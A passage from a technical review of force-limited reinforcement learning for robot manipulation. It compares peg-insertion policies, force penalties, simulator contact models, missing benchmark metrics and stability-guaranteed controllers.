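The main baseline was VICES, a form of variable impedance control from *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues, 2019). A VICES policy sets the controller's stiffness, damping and set point, so it can regulate force only indirectly. The comparison also included a position-only policy with fixed, fairly soft gains.

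### Broken pegs in simulation

The simulated peg had to enter an 8 mm hole with about 0.5 mm of clearance. A force above 10 newtons broke the peg and ended the trial. The policy received an estimate of the hole's position with a random error that had a standard deviation of 1 mm. The researchers trained five policies of each kind and tested each one 100 times.

| Policy | Success | Broken pegs | Average force |
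|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 95.4% | 1.6% | 1.9 N |
| VICES | 95.2% | 1.4% | 2.0 N |
| Hybrid, ordinary training | 98.2% | 0.4% | 3.0 N |
| Hybrid, MATCH | 97.0% | 0% | 2.7 N |
| Hybrid, MATCH without the contact term | 82.0% | 8.2% | 1.7 N |

The policies with the highest average force broke the fewest pegs, and those with the lowest broke the most. This can happen because average force depends on how long the tool is in contact as well as how hard it presses. Suppose one policy taps the rim of the hole with 8 newtons for a quarter of the trial, while another presses on it with 3 newtons throughout. The first has the lower average, 2 newtons compared with 3, but comes much closer to breaking the peg. The policies trained without the contact term touched the workpiece about a third as often during training as the other hybrid policies, which probably explains their low average.

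Peak force, the highest value in a trial, is the best guide to whether a brittle part will crack. Sustained force, which lasts for perhaps half a second or more, matters for materials that give way slowly, such as foam. Impulse, the average force multiplied by its duration, determines how much speed a loose object picks up. An impulse of 0.5 newton-seconds sets a free 1 kg object moving at half a metre per second. The break rate in this study is based only on whether peak force passed 10 newtons.

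The gap between VICES and MATCH in broken pegs is weaker evidence than it looks. VICES broke seven pegs in 500 trials, and the published spread implies that one of the five policies broke six of them. This reads the spread as a standard deviation, because it is too large to be the standard error that the paper calls it. When the researchers increased the error in the hole's position, VICES and the hybrid policies did not differ significantly in success or breakage. Both did better than the position-only policies, and the hybrid policies broke pegs less than half as often as the position-only ones.

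At the largest error, up to 7.5 mm in either direction, the hybrid policies succeeded in nearly 40% of trials, about 10 percentage points more than position-only policies. The advantage held with unbreakable pegs, where the researchers report success rates 17.1% better for MATCH and 21.1% better for VICES. Regulating force therefore helped the robot find the hole even when nothing penalised high force.

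### The same comparison on a real arm

For the hardware trials, Brown and colleagues used a 3D-printed peg and hole with a Franka arm and raised the breaking-force limit to 20 newtons. They estimated the forces from the joint torques, so a recorded break means that the estimate exceeded 20 newtons, whether or not the peg cracked.

The researchers also smoothed the force estimates. Every millisecond, the new value combined 8% of the latest reading with 92% of the previous smoothed value. A 60-newton impact lasting 3 milliseconds would raise the smoothed force from zero to only about 13 newtons. If the breaking rule used smoothed values, it could have missed short, hard impacts.

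The researchers first ran all five policies of each kind with no error in the hole's position, then tested the best of each kind with increasing errors. The paper's text lists 100 trials at each higher error level, but a figure caption lists 50. At the 7.5 mm level, MATCH succeeded in 68% of trials and the position-only policy in 33%, a gap too large to attribute to chance with either number of trials. MATCH succeeded about as often as VICES, with up to about 30% less average force.

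In simulation, by contrast, MATCH had the higher average force. The hardware policies had trained with more variation in the simulated physics, and the researchers had retuned the controller for the real arm, so either change might explain the reversal. The comparison also used only one selected policy of each kind, so the difference could be specific to that pair. According to the text, VICES also reached much higher maximum forces than the other policies, but according to the caption, the same plot shows energy use, so the claim about peak force is uncertain.

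The position-only policy often lost contact and hit the surface again in what the researchers call a more chaotic search. It also caused the only recorded break, in 1 of 100 trials, but one break is not enough to show that this policy was more dangerous. The repeated loss of contact is better evidence of danger because the researchers also saw it in simulation, though they give no count.

### Why pressing hard can earn more reward

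A peg that searches for a hole by sliding over a surface has to stay in contact, or it may pass over the hole without dropping in. Pressing down also creates friction, which steadies the peg against sideways disturbances. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, pressing with 10 newtons resists up to 3 newtons from the side, while pressing with 3 newtons resists only 0.9. Brown and colleagues suggest that the higher average forces of their hybrid policies helped in this way. The benefit is limited because more friction also makes the peg harder to slide.

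Force can also make up for poor alignment. Suppose the hole has an edge sloping at 45 degrees, and the peg lands on the slope because the policy has put the set point 3 mm to one side. If the robot's sideways stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, moving the peg over the hole takes 3 newtons of sideways force. The slope turns a downward push into a sideways one, but friction reduces the sideways force to (1 − μ)/(1 + μ) of the downward force, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.3, the robot has to push down with about 5.6 newtons. A policy that always pushes down with 10 newtons will succeed at this error and at larger ones, without learning to align the peg any better.

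Martín-Martín and colleagues saw a related effect in 2019, when they trained a simulated arm to open a door. Policies with a fixed low stiffness could not overcome the door's friction. Policies with medium, high or variable stiffness opened it almost every time, but those with a fixed high stiffness exerted higher forces. The reward reflected this difference only because the researchers had included a penalty for force.

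A reward that favours finishing early encourages faster movement, which makes impacts harder. When a tool of mass m hits a springy surface at speed v, the peak force is about v√(Km), where K is the stiffness of the contact. For a 2 kg tool and a contact stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 7 newtons at 5 cm per second and 14 newtons at 10 cm per second. The faster approach would snap the peg that breaks at 10 newtons, but would only save time if the peg were unbreakable.

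### What thresholds and penalties change

In their door and wiping tasks, Martín-Martín and colleagues penalised force only above 40 newtons, the most their real arm could carry. The VICES policies wiped a simulated table with an average force of 28 newtons, which was less than some other policies used and well below the penalty threshold. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (Zhu, Kang and Chen, 2022) later kept the 40-newton threshold, and its real robot wiped a whiteboard with a maximum force of about 5 newtons. The two forces are not directly comparable because the tools and surfaces differed, but a penalty that starts at 40 newtons does not favour 5 newtons over 28.

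Limiting force at the tool also does not limit force on the rest of the arm. Zhu and colleagues put an unfamiliar object on the whiteboard, which made the policy swing the arm into a plastic water bottle. Their controller detects such collisions from the joint torques and then yields. A VICES controller without this feature wiped with a similar force at the tool but hit the bottle with about three times as much force, visibly deforming it. This was a small demonstration, reported without a table of success rates.

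Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, use a threshold that the operator can change. The policy receives the measured force and the threshold F_th as inputs, and at every step the reward falls by

β × max(0, F − F_th)

where F is the size of the contact force and β sets the price of each excess newton. Because the threshold varies during training, the operator can later choose a value without retraining the policy.

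As with an energy penalty, the reward gained by finishing sooner can exceed the force penalty. If the threshold is 7.5 newtons, a policy that acts 15 times a second and presses with 12.5 newtons for one second loses 75β. If the extra force adds 3 points of reward, pressing hard still increases the total reward when β is below 0.04. In one experiment, Noseworthy and colleagues set the threshold at 7.5 newtons and compared it with the average force in each trial, so a trial's average could be below the threshold even if its peak force was above it.

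Raising the price of force too far can stop the robot from touching anything. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated hand to press a block with more than 5 newtons, for a reward of 1. They penalised the rise in force from one step to the next. For a rise of m newtons at one fingertip, the penalty was

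m / (1 + e^(4 − 2m))

Increasing the force from zero to 5 newtons in a single step incurs a penalty of about 5, so the policy scores about −4 even with the reward of 1. Increasing it in five steps of 1 newton incurs a total penalty of 0.6, for a net score of 0.4. A hand that never touches the block scores zero, which is better than the abrupt press. Untrained policies encounter the penalties before they discover the gradual press, and in the experiment they learned to avoid contact.

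Huang and colleagues solved this by adding a reward for touches whose penalty a separate network predicted badly. The reward encouraged the hand to try new kinds of contact, and it applied mainly where penalties were small. The hand learned the task as quickly as it did without a penalty, and its contact was gentler. However, the penalty covers only sudden increases in force. A finger that builds up to 50 newtons in half-newton steps over five seconds incurs a total penalty of 2.4, about half the penalty for one sudden 5-newton press.

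A hard limit on force, like a large penalty, can teach a policy to avoid contact. In another version of the task, the block broke if the force rose by more than 3 newtons in one step, which ended the trial with a score of −0.5. Policies with no other incentive to be gentle broke the block a few times and then learned to leave it alone, even though success was worth 5. When Brown and colleagues trained position-only policies with larger errors in the hole's position, some similarly became too cautious and performed poorly.

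### When gentler policies also succeed more often

Noseworthy and colleagues tested their policies on a real arm with an 8 mm peg and introduced errors of up to 5 mm in the hole's position. They compared FORGE with versions that had no force penalty and with policies from an earlier framework, IndustReal, that receive no force readings. Each row below covers 45 trials.

| Policy | Success | Mean force | Maximum force |
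|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N |
| No force penalty, same stiffness | 71% | 10.7 N | 16.6 N |
| No force penalty, lower stiffness | 64% | 6.9 N | 11.9 N |
| IndustReal | 82% | 9.5 N | 21.2 N |

FORGE and IndustReal differ by a single success in 45 trials, yet IndustReal's mean and maximum forces were about 1.7 times as high.

In the peg task, the success rate was lower without the penalty, which suggests that lower force did not come at the expense of success, though 45 trials are too few to be sure. The evidence is stronger in a second task, fitting a gear between other gears. FORGE succeeded in 98% of trials, compared with 73% for the version without a penalty at the same stiffness.

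Excessive force can make a part slip in the gripper, which makes the robot's estimate of the part's position inaccurate. If two fingers each squeeze a part with 20 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.3, the part slips once the contact force exceeds 12 newtons. When the task was to thread a small nut onto a bolt, the nut always slipped out of the gripper under the policies without a force penalty. FORGE threaded it in 69% of trials with a mean force of 7.8 newtons, while IndustReal managed 36% with 12.6 newtons. FORGE also had force readings and more varied training, so the penalty does not explain the whole gap. Without force readings, FORGE's success rate fell to 40%, although its mean force rose only to 8.3 newtons.

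Lowering the controller's stiffness is a cruder way to reduce force. In the peg task, it brought the maximum force below FORGE's, but the robot succeeded in only 64% of trials. A soft controller limits force even when the task needs more, whereas a policy with force readings can press harder at some stages than others.

The gear task also shows that mean force leaves out how long a policy takes. FORGE's mean was 8.0 newtons and IndustReal's was 9.8, but FORGE needed about 3.1 seconds to succeed and IndustReal needed 8.4. Multiplying mean force by time gives a rough impulse of 25 newton-seconds for FORGE and 83 for IndustReal, more than three times as much.

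Other studies support this finding with different measures. In the 2024 maze, Zhang and colleagues counted pushes above a force limit, so a push 1 newton over counted the same as one 100 newtons over. During training, their variable-stiffness policy had fewer violations and more successes with a recovery mechanism than without it, but took slightly longer to reach the exit. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports high success rates together with smooth, energy-safe contact on several kinds of surface. *ManipForce* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for policies that learned from human demonstrations, adding force readings to camera images raised success to an average of 83% over six tasks. The higher success rate does not by itself show that contact was gentler.

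Some tasks need high force. Noseworthy and colleagues tested a snap-fit buckle that closes only when pushed with 15 newtons. They started with a force threshold of 7.5 newtons and raised it by 5 newtons after each attempt that the policy did not report as successful. The buckle closed in all ten runs. In nine of them it closed on the third attempt, when the threshold was 17.5 newtons. In the other it closed on the second attempt, when the threshold was 12.5 newtons, so the policy must have pressed harder than the threshold.

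When the threshold was high from the start and the initial positions varied more, the robot closed the buckle in only six of ten trials. The researchers blame an unstable grasp that let the part slip. They also note that one threshold cannot suit the whole task, because the robot should press lightly until the two halves line up and only then push hard.

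## What simulators leave out and benchmarks do not score

Many of the policies described so far learned in simulation, where a formula determines how hard a wall pushes back. If that formula damps a vibration that a real wall would sustain, a policy can pass every simulated test and still shake on the robot. Revealing that vibration in simulation requires more accurate physics. A simulator may also reproduce harmful contact accurately while the researchers record only whether the task succeeded. In that case, better records would be enough to reveal the harm.

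### How a simulator computes contact

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, start from three rules for rigid objects. Under the Signorini condition, two surfaces can push each other apart but cannot pull each other together, and the push disappears as soon as they separate:

F_n ≥ 0,  v_n ≥ 0,  F_n v_n = 0

F_n is the normal force between the surfaces and v_n is the speed at which they separate. Coulomb's law limits friction to μF_n, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Under the maximum dissipation principle, friction at a sliding contact acts directly against the motion, so it removes energy as fast as Coulomb's law allows.

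A simulator has to find forces that satisfy these rules at every contact at once. This is difficult because the force at one contact changes the motion at the others, and whether a contact sticks or slides depends on forces the simulator has yet to compute. Most simulators therefore simplify the rules. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) compares the resulting errors.

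| Contact model | Simulators that use it | Error it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Siconos, Kamino | none in the contact law, but the calculation may not converge |
| Friction limit shaped like a pyramid instead of a cone | PhysX | friction depends on the direction of sliding |
| Relaxed rules | Chrono | sliding objects lift off the surface |
| Relaxed rules and softened contact | MuJoCo, Drake | lift-off, penetration, and slow slipping where an object should stick |

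Lift-off happens because the relaxed rules let the surfaces keep pushing on each other while they separate, which adds energy to the object. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a cube sliding across a plane, where they could calculate the energy loss exactly. Under the relaxed rules, the cube bounced and its energy differed significantly from the calculated curve, while the simulation with the exact rules followed the curve closely.

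They also tested their own version of RaiSim's contact model, since RaiSim is a closed-source simulator. This version came closer to the curve than the relaxed rules did but removed too little energy, because its friction did not always directly oppose the sliding. Beker and colleagues list RaiSim among the exact models but warn that their classification is approximate.

At the speeds of most contact work, the gap that opens between a sliding object and the surface is small. It equals hμv, where h is the simulator's time step, μ is the friction coefficient and v is the sliding speed. With μ at 0.3, the gap is 0.015 mm at 5 cm per second with a 1 millisecond step, and 3 mm at 1 metre per second with a 10 millisecond step. Results for a simulated four-legged robot fit this pattern. The choice of contact model hardly affected the robot's speed on flat, high-friction ground, where its feet mostly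 stuck, but changed it significantly on bumpy, slippery ground.

### Soft simulated walls

Softened contact matters more for vibration. Zhang and colleagues trained the maze policies in MuJoCo, which treats each contact as a spring and damper. By default, the contact is critically damped with a time constant of 0.02 seconds, according to the *Modeling* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation. Critical damping is the least damping at which a spring settles without overshooting.

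A second setting, d, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how strongly the contact resists. By default, it rises from 0.9 at the surface to 0.95 at a depth of 1 mm. If d is constant, the documented formulas give

r̈ + (2/τ)ṙ + r/τ² = (1 − d)F/m

Here r is how far the tool has sunk into the wall, ṙ and r̈ are its speed and acceleration into the wall, m is the tool's mass and F is the force pressing it in. For a 2 kg tool, with d at 0.95, this becomes

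40r̈ + 4,000ṙ + 100,000r = F

While in contact, the tool moves as if it weighed 40 kg and were connected to a spring of 100,000 N/m and a damper of 4,000 N s/m. A steady push of 30 N sinks it by 0.3 mm, which seems realistic. The damping seems less realistic because it is about 90 times the highest damping in the maze controller.

In an earlier example, a force alternating by 3 newtons ten times a second excited a resonance on a surface with a stiffness of 7,000 newtons per metre, and the contact force varied by about 7 newtons in each direction. With MuJoCo's default contact settings, the contact force would vary by only about 3 newtons. A policy that presses with an average of 5 newtons would therefore stay in contact in the simulation but bounce on the real surface.

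A simulator's default contact settings can also understate the force of an impact. Suppose the 2 kg tool hits a wall at 5 cm per second. In the simulation, the force peaks at about 10 newtons. On a steel fixture with a contact stiffness of 1,000,000 newtons per metre and little damping, it peaks at about 71 newtons. Under the maze's limit of 40 newtons, the same approach would pass in simulation but fail on the steel fixture.

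A designer can shorten the time constant to 2 milliseconds, which raises the calculated peak to 100 newtons, higher than on the steel fixture. MuJoCo normally enforces a time constant of at least twice the time step, so harder contact requires smaller steps and slower training. Other simulators have adopted the same convention. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes contact as a critically damped spring with MuJoCo-style settings, and Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* explains that its MuJoCo solver uses MuJoCo's default time constant and damping when the user's stiffness or damping is zero or negative.

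Researchers disagree about whether this softness is a flaw. In MuJoCo's *Computation*, the developers argue that every material deforms and that the parts of a robot that make contact are usually soft by design. They regard rigid and soft models as different approximations to reality, and consider deviations from the rigid rules more realistic for soft contact. Le Lidec and colleagues reply that the developers chose this softness to make the calculation easier, without a physical justification.

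The formula above supports their objection. With the same settings, the simulated wall would be twice as stiff for a 4 kg tool as for a 2 kg tool, although a real wall's stiffness does not depend on what hits it. Softness is defensible when it is set from measurements of the robot and the surface. Beker and colleagues still call softened models the default choice for reinforcement learning, which needs many fast and reliable simulations, but consider them less suitable where physical accuracy matters.

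Softening also affects friction. In the softened models that Beker and colleagues analyse, a pen held between two fingers slips slowly downwards however hard the fingers squeeze. A peg that would jam in a corner of a real maze might creep free in such a simulation, so the policy would never have to learn how to get it unstuck. The loss of static friction might also weaken a vibration in which the tool repeatedly sticks and slips. But softening can also cause oscillation. When Le Lidec and colleagues softened the floor under a simulated standing robot and pushed the robot sideways, its contacts oscillated instead of holding still.

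### Energy from the time step

Even with a realistic wall, a simulator can add or remove energy as it advances the motion from one time step to the next. According to Beker and colleagues, most simulators use a method called symplectic Euler. It computes the new velocity first, then uses it to compute the new position:

v_new = v + ha
x_new = x + hv_new

Here a is the acceleration. Under a constant force, a real mass would move by h times the average of the old and new velocities. The small difference can cancel the energy that a digital controller adds.

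As described earlier, a controller that holds its spring force constant for a sampling period T acts like a negative damper of strength KT/2. If the simulated controller updates once per time step, symplectic Euler removes this effect completely for a mass on a spring. If the simulator takes n steps for each controller update, the strength of the simulated negative damper is

(1 − 1/n)KT/2

Two simulation steps per controller update therefore reproduce half the effect, and ten reproduce 90%. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a controller that updates every millisecond, the full effect is only 0.5 N s/m, so leaving it out matters mainly for robots with little friction. If a policy updates every 50 milliseconds and the simulation uses 1 millisecond steps, n is 50 and the simulation reproduces almost all of the effect.

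Other methods remove energy. In September 2026, MuJoCo's developers introduced an integrator that calculates spring forces at the end of each time step. For a simple spring, this acts like a damper whose strength is the stiffness times the time step. If a designer models the controller's spring as a MuJoCo position servo with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a 1 millisecond step, the simulation adds 1 N s/m of damping, while the real controller would subtract 0.5 N s/m. The developers recommend this integrator when stiff springs or position servos interact with contacts, because it remains stable with much larger time steps. That makes training more reliable, but it also makes the simulation less likely to reveal a vibration caused by sampling.

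A simulation can also become unstable when the robot would not. In an example from MuJoCo's documentation, the simulation of a pendulum mechanism quickly diverges with two of MuJoCo's integrators, loses energy with a third and conserves energy well with a fourth. A growing vibration in simulation therefore does not by itself show that a policy is unstable.

A simple check is to repeat the run with a smaller time step. If a policy's vibration disappears, it probably came from the calculation. If it remains, the simulator is at least solving its equations consistently, although they may still describe the wall or the robot inaccurately. Le Lidec and colleagues did this check with a cube dragged across a plane, using steps of 0.01 milliseconds as the reference. Results from the relaxed contact rules changed more with the time step than those from the exact rules.

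### What training simulations omit

Researchers often use domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics from one training run to the next, to prepare policies for differences between simulation and reality. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025), for example, varied the object's mass, centre of mass, friction and size, as well as the controller's gains, and added noise to the observations. Its list does not include command delays or joint flexibility.

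Several properties of a real robot affect stability but are easy to leave out of a training simulation.

| Property | Effect on the robot | Failure that its absence can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Communication delay | Forces respond to an old position or velocity | Vibration that grows during contact |
| Joint flexibility | The motor and tool can vibrate against each other | Shaking excited by rapid commands |
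| Sensor noise | The policy turns errors in its readings into commands | Jitter from a policy with a steep response |
| Sensor filtering | Readings arrive late and short peaks look smaller | Slow reactions to impacts and underestimated forces |
| Limited torque-loop bandwidth | Motors follow rapid force commands late and weakly | Loss of virtual damping at high frequencies |

Joint flexibility can give an arm a resonance that the policy's commands can excite, and a simulator with rigid joints leaves this resonance out. Suppose a joint with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre connects 4 kg on the motor side to a 2 kg tool. The two masses vibrate against each other at about 19.5 cycles per second. A policy that updates its command 40 times a second and reverses it at every update shakes the arm at 20 cycles per second, close to the resonance.

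The torque loop is the fast controller that makes each motor produce the commanded torque. Its bandwidth is roughly the highest frequency it can follow. If the loop behaves like a simple filter with a bandwidth of 50 cycles per second, its output lags by about 3 milliseconds at low frequencies, and at 50 cycles per second the virtual damper provides only half its intended damping.

Delay can make a damper add energy instead of removing it. Suppose the 2 kg tool presses on the steel fixture and the controller has a virtual damper of 45 N s/m. The tool and fixture vibrate at 113 cycles per second, so each cycle takes 8.9 milliseconds. If the controller updates every millisecond, the damping force lags by about 1 millisecond, because the controller has to estimate the velocity and holds the force constant between updates. With this delay, the damper still removes energy, but only as much as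 an ideal damper of about 33 N s/m.

If communication adds another 3 milliseconds, the force arrives 4 milliseconds late, almost half a cycle. The force then pushes in the direction of motion and acts like a damper of about −41 N s/m. If friction and the steel together supply only 20 N s/m of damping, the vibration doubles about every 0.13 seconds.

To reveal this instability, a simulation needs both the delay and a fixture as stiff and lightly damped as steel. If it added only the delay and kept MuJoCo's default contact settings, their 4,000 N s/m of damping would overwhelm the −41 N s/m. Changing only the fixture would not be enough either, because without the delay the virtual damper would still remove energy. A study that varies one property at a time can therefore miss the problem.

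It also needs time steps short enough to represent a vibration of 113 cycles per second. Steps of 5 milliseconds would give fewer than two calculations per cycle, too few to reproduce the motion.

### Comparisons with measured contact

*Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues, 2017) fitted six common contact models to recorded impacts. It found an upper bound on how well these models, and rigid-body models in general, could perform on the task, so better parameters alone would not remove all the error. The fitted parameters were hard to interpret physically, which means that a value that reproduces a set of impacts is not necessarily a property of the material. An engineer who reuses that value for a different tool or speed has little reason to expect the same accuracy.

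*Experimental Validation of Contact Dynamics for In-Hand Manipulation* (2017) tested two models against a large set of recorded experiments in which a robot moved an object within its grasp. It calls the usual assumption that objects touch at single points mostly unrealistic, but notes that more detailed models take longer to compute and are hard to calibrate. Both studies examined how well models predict contact, but did not test whether a learned policy that is stable in simulation remains stable on a robot.

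In more recent work, Hsieh and colleagues used a simplified simulation to train a policy for fastening nuts and turning screwdrivers with a robot hand. They attached each simulated nut or handle to a fixed base with a simple rotating joint instead of modelling the screw threads. The policy learned a useful finger motion but could not complete the real tasks by itself.

The researchers then had a person guide the arm while the policy moved the fingers, and trained new policies on the recordings. New policies given touch readings and a short history of observations averaged 95% to 99% of the required progress on four nut shapes, with ten trials per shape. Those given neither averaged 30% to 75%. Real data made up for much of what the simulation lacked, but the progress measure does not show how hard the fingers pressed.

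A simulator that matches the real robot on one quantity may also not match it on another. In the maze study, for example, the simulated and real arms had similar energy rankings, but that is little evidence that they agree on fast vibration.

### Behaviour that nobody records

A benchmark that reports only a success rate can miss harmful behaviour even when the simulator produces it. To move the robot, the simulator has to compute contact forces and velocities at every time step. A 30-second trial with 1-millisecond steps produces 30,000 values for each force, but the success rate records only whether the trial succeeded. Saving the peak force, the energy delivered and a frequency spectrum would add little computation to the simulation.

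Hsieh and colleagues made the simulated nut unusually thick for training so that the policy would not learn to push hard on it from below. A measure of how far the nut had turned would not distinguish that strategy from a gentler one.

How often researchers record data matters as much as which quantities they record. The 71-newton impact on the steel fixture lasts about 4.4 milliseconds. If researchers save one force reading per policy command, at 20 commands a second, they have less than a one-in-ten chance of catching any part of it. A log with 1,000 readings a second would contain four or five readings from the same impact. Slow recording can also hide vibration. If a force varies at exactly ten cycles a second and is recorded ten times a second, every reading falls at the same point in the cycle, so the force appears constant.

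A high simulated force at one corner of an object is weak evidence of damage unless the model also represents how the object deforms. Beker and colleagues give the example of a rigid box resting on four corners. The box's motion determines the total force, but that force can be split among the corners in many ways without changing the motion. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a cube on a plane, some solvers added opposing friction forces at the corners, as if the plane were stretching the cube. These forces came from the calculation and had no effect on the cube's motion.

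Detailed contact data from failures and near misses on real robots is scarce. In their survey of safe learning, Zhang and colleagues raise this problem for policies that act on camera images and written instructions, and call for standard measures of force and constraint violations. They also list the lack of standard benchmarks as an open problem for safe learning in contact-rich tasks generally.

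Near misses provide evidence before anything breaks. Suppose a fixture breaks at 100 newtons and a policy completes 50 trials without breaking it, although its peak force often reaches 90. To learn why the force gets so high, researchers would need synchronized records of force, motion and commands from just before each peak. With only a list of broken fixtures, they could not tell whether the cause was a fast approach, a growing vibration or a set point too far inside the surface.

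A force limit also depends on what the robot touches. The limits in the maze and peg experiments do not establish how hard a robot may press on a person, and Zhang and colleagues treat human factors and safety standards as a separate aspect of safety. For people, contact area matters as well as force. A push of 40 newtons produces a pressure of 0.4 megapascals over a square centimetre, but 40 megapascals over a square millimetre. A benchmark that records only force would record the same value for a blunt tool and a sharp corner pressed at the same force.

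### What ContactBench can measure

*ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared set of physical tasks that could make such comparisons easier. It has 36 tasks based on eight everyday skills, such as inserting a plug, turning a door handle and pulling one object from a pile. Thirty-one of the tasks are short, and five combine several skills. Laboratories can 3D-print more than 40 standard objects, each with a matching simulation model.

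Springs inside some of the objects set how hard the robot has to push or turn. A researcher can make an outlet tighter without changing its appearance, so a policy that relies on a camera cannot detect the difference before contact. The simulation models also have adjustable resistance.

Xiang and colleagues tested four methods for training policies on six of the short tasks. Diffusion Policy and π0.5 used only vision, while Reactive Diffusion Policy and Foundation Tactile Policy also used touch. Performance was mixed. The vision-only policies had difficulty detecting and reacting to contact, but adding touch did not meaningfully improve the results. The researchers suggest that the touch sensors covered too little of the contact and that the policies had difficulty turning touch readings into suitable actions.

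These policies learned from demonstrations, so their results do not show how often reinforcement learning produces excessive force or instability. The results do show that information about contact is not enough to make a policy respond well. That could also be true of policies trained by reinforcement learning, but researchers would have to train such policies on the same tasks to find out.

Xiang and colleagues warn that a robot following a rigid path can quickly build up damaging force if it misjudges how a door or handle moves. The handle can still turn and the door can still open while this force pushes sideways on the handle, so a success rate would not reveal the force.

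The springs can be used to measure excess force. If a plug needs 20 newtons to slide into its outlet, a policy that pushes with 25 and one that pushes with 80 can both seat it. Since the required force is known, a researcher could record how far each policy exceeds it, then repeat the test with a tighter outlet to see whether the policy adjusts. Measuring the same insertion in the matching simulation would also show whether the simulator reproduces the excess.

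## Trials of policies with stability or energy limits built in

If missing limits cause the failures, adding limits should prevent those failures, though this may reduce success, speed or range of motion. Some researchers restrict the form of the policy so that no choice of its parameters can make the robot unstable. Others leave the form unrestricted and limit the energy or power the policy can use.

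### Springs and dampers that are always stable

Khader, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-Guaranteed Reinforcement Learning for Contact-rich Manipulation*, wanted every trial to be stable, including the clumsy ones at the start of training. Their policy is a mixture of springs and dampers. In one direction it commands the force

F = −K₀x − D₀v − Σ w_k(x)[K_k(x − x_k) + D_k v]

Here x is the tool's position measured from the goal and v is its velocity. The spring K₀ always pulls towards the goal. Each other spring pulls towards its own point x_k, with a weight w_k that depends on the tool's position. The mixture can therefore guide the tool round a corner, or become less stiff as the tool nears the hole.

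The stiffness depends only on position, so for motion along a single axis, each spring returns only the energy it has stored. For motion along several axes, this also requires weights of a particular form, which depends on each spring's stiffness and centre. If the weights have that form and every stiffness and damping matrix is positive definite, the robot is passive and comes to rest at the goal in free air. When a stiffness matrix is positive definite, displacing the tool in any direction stores energy.

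Training must therefore never try a matrix that breaks this rule. Ordinary random variation could produce one, since a stiffness with a mean of 50 newtons per metre and a standard deviation of 30 would be negative about 5% of the time. Khader and colleagues instead draw each matrix from a Wishart distribution, which produces only positive definite matrices. In each iteration they draw 15 candidate policies, run each one once, keep the best three and centre the next draw on those. The spread depends on a parameter ν. The standard deviation of a stiffness is √(2/ν) times its mean, which is 26% of the mean when ν is 30 and about 3% when ν is 2,000.

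In simulation, a seven-joint arm had to insert a 24 mm peg into a square hole 25 mm wide. The stable policies converged in about 50 iterations and 750 trials, while VICES, the variable impedance baseline, took about 100 iterations and 3,000 trials. But only the stable method had an informed start. The researchers had chosen its initial springs to carry the tool close to the goal in the time allowed, and without that start the method never succeeded. The comparison therefore does not show that stability speeds up learning.

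A simpler task, sliding a simulated 2 kg block into a slot without rotating it, gives a fairer comparison because neither method had a head start. On two versions, the stable method learned from fewer trials than VICES. Neither method solved a third version, even when the researchers gave the stable policy 16 extra springs. They believe this version needs rewards for intermediate positions. Because VICES has no stability constraint and also failed, the result does not show that the constraint caused the stable method's failure.

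The methods differed most visibly early in training. During the first ten iterations of the peg task, VICES moved the tool across much of the robot's working range, and the tool could end up almost anywhere. The stable policies kept it in a much smaller region and brought it as near to the goal as the surroundings allowed, which makes training on a real robot safer. Stability explains only part of this difference, because the stable policy has the goal's position built in from the first trial, whereas VICES has to learn it from the reward. A tool can also move smoothly to the wrong place, so VICES's wide movements don't by themselves show that it was unstable.

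On a real YuMi arm, with a clearance of 0.5 mm, 11 of 15 trials succeeded at iteration 20, after about 300 trials in total. The researchers stopped training there because they had decided to stop once at least 10 of 15 trials succeeded and the reward had levelled off. Each of the 15 trials used a slightly different candidate policy, so this was not a test of a finished policy. The researchers did not run an unconstrained policy on the real arm.

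As with any passive controller, the guarantee does not limit force. If a peg missed the opening and rested on the surface 4 cm above its goal, a controller with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre would press it down with 40 newtons until the trial ended.

The proof also assumes that the force changes continuously, but the robot's controller updated it 100 times a second. At that rate, Colgate and Schenkel's condition requires more than 50 N s/m of physical damping for a virtual spring of 1,000 N/m with a virtual damper of 45 N s/m. Joint friction may supply some of this damping, but the proof does not show that it supplies enough.

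### Neural networks with the same guarantee

A few springs can produce only fairly simple motions. Khader, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Deep Energy Shaping Policies for Stability-Guaranteed Manipulation*, replaced most of them with a neural network that computes a potential energy Ψ for each position. The tool then moves like a ball rolling into a bowl, and a second network sets the damping:

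F = −Kx − dΨ/dx − D(v)v

The total energy is the energy of the spring, the bowl and the moving mass m:

E = ½Kx² + Ψ(x) + ½mv²

If an object pushes on the tool with force f, this energy changes at the rate

dE/dt = fv − D(v)v²

The first network's layout makes the bowl convex, with its lowest point at the goal. The second network's layout keeps D positive, so the last term can only remove energy and the robot is passive. Both properties hold for any weights, so training can vary the weights freely from one trial to the next. However, adding random noise to the commands would invalidate the proof.

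In a simulated block task, a single spring failed because it could not move the block along a curved path, while the network succeeded. The researchers then trained a real arm to insert a peg with 1 mm of clearance. They tested it from increasingly scattered starting positions, with 15 trials at each level.

| Scatter of each joint's starting angle (standard deviation) | Successful insertions |
|---|---|
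| 0.02 radians, or about 1° | 15 of 15 |
| 0.04 radians | 12 of 15 |
| 0.05 radians | 9 of 15 |
| 0.1 radians, or about 6° | 5 of 15 |

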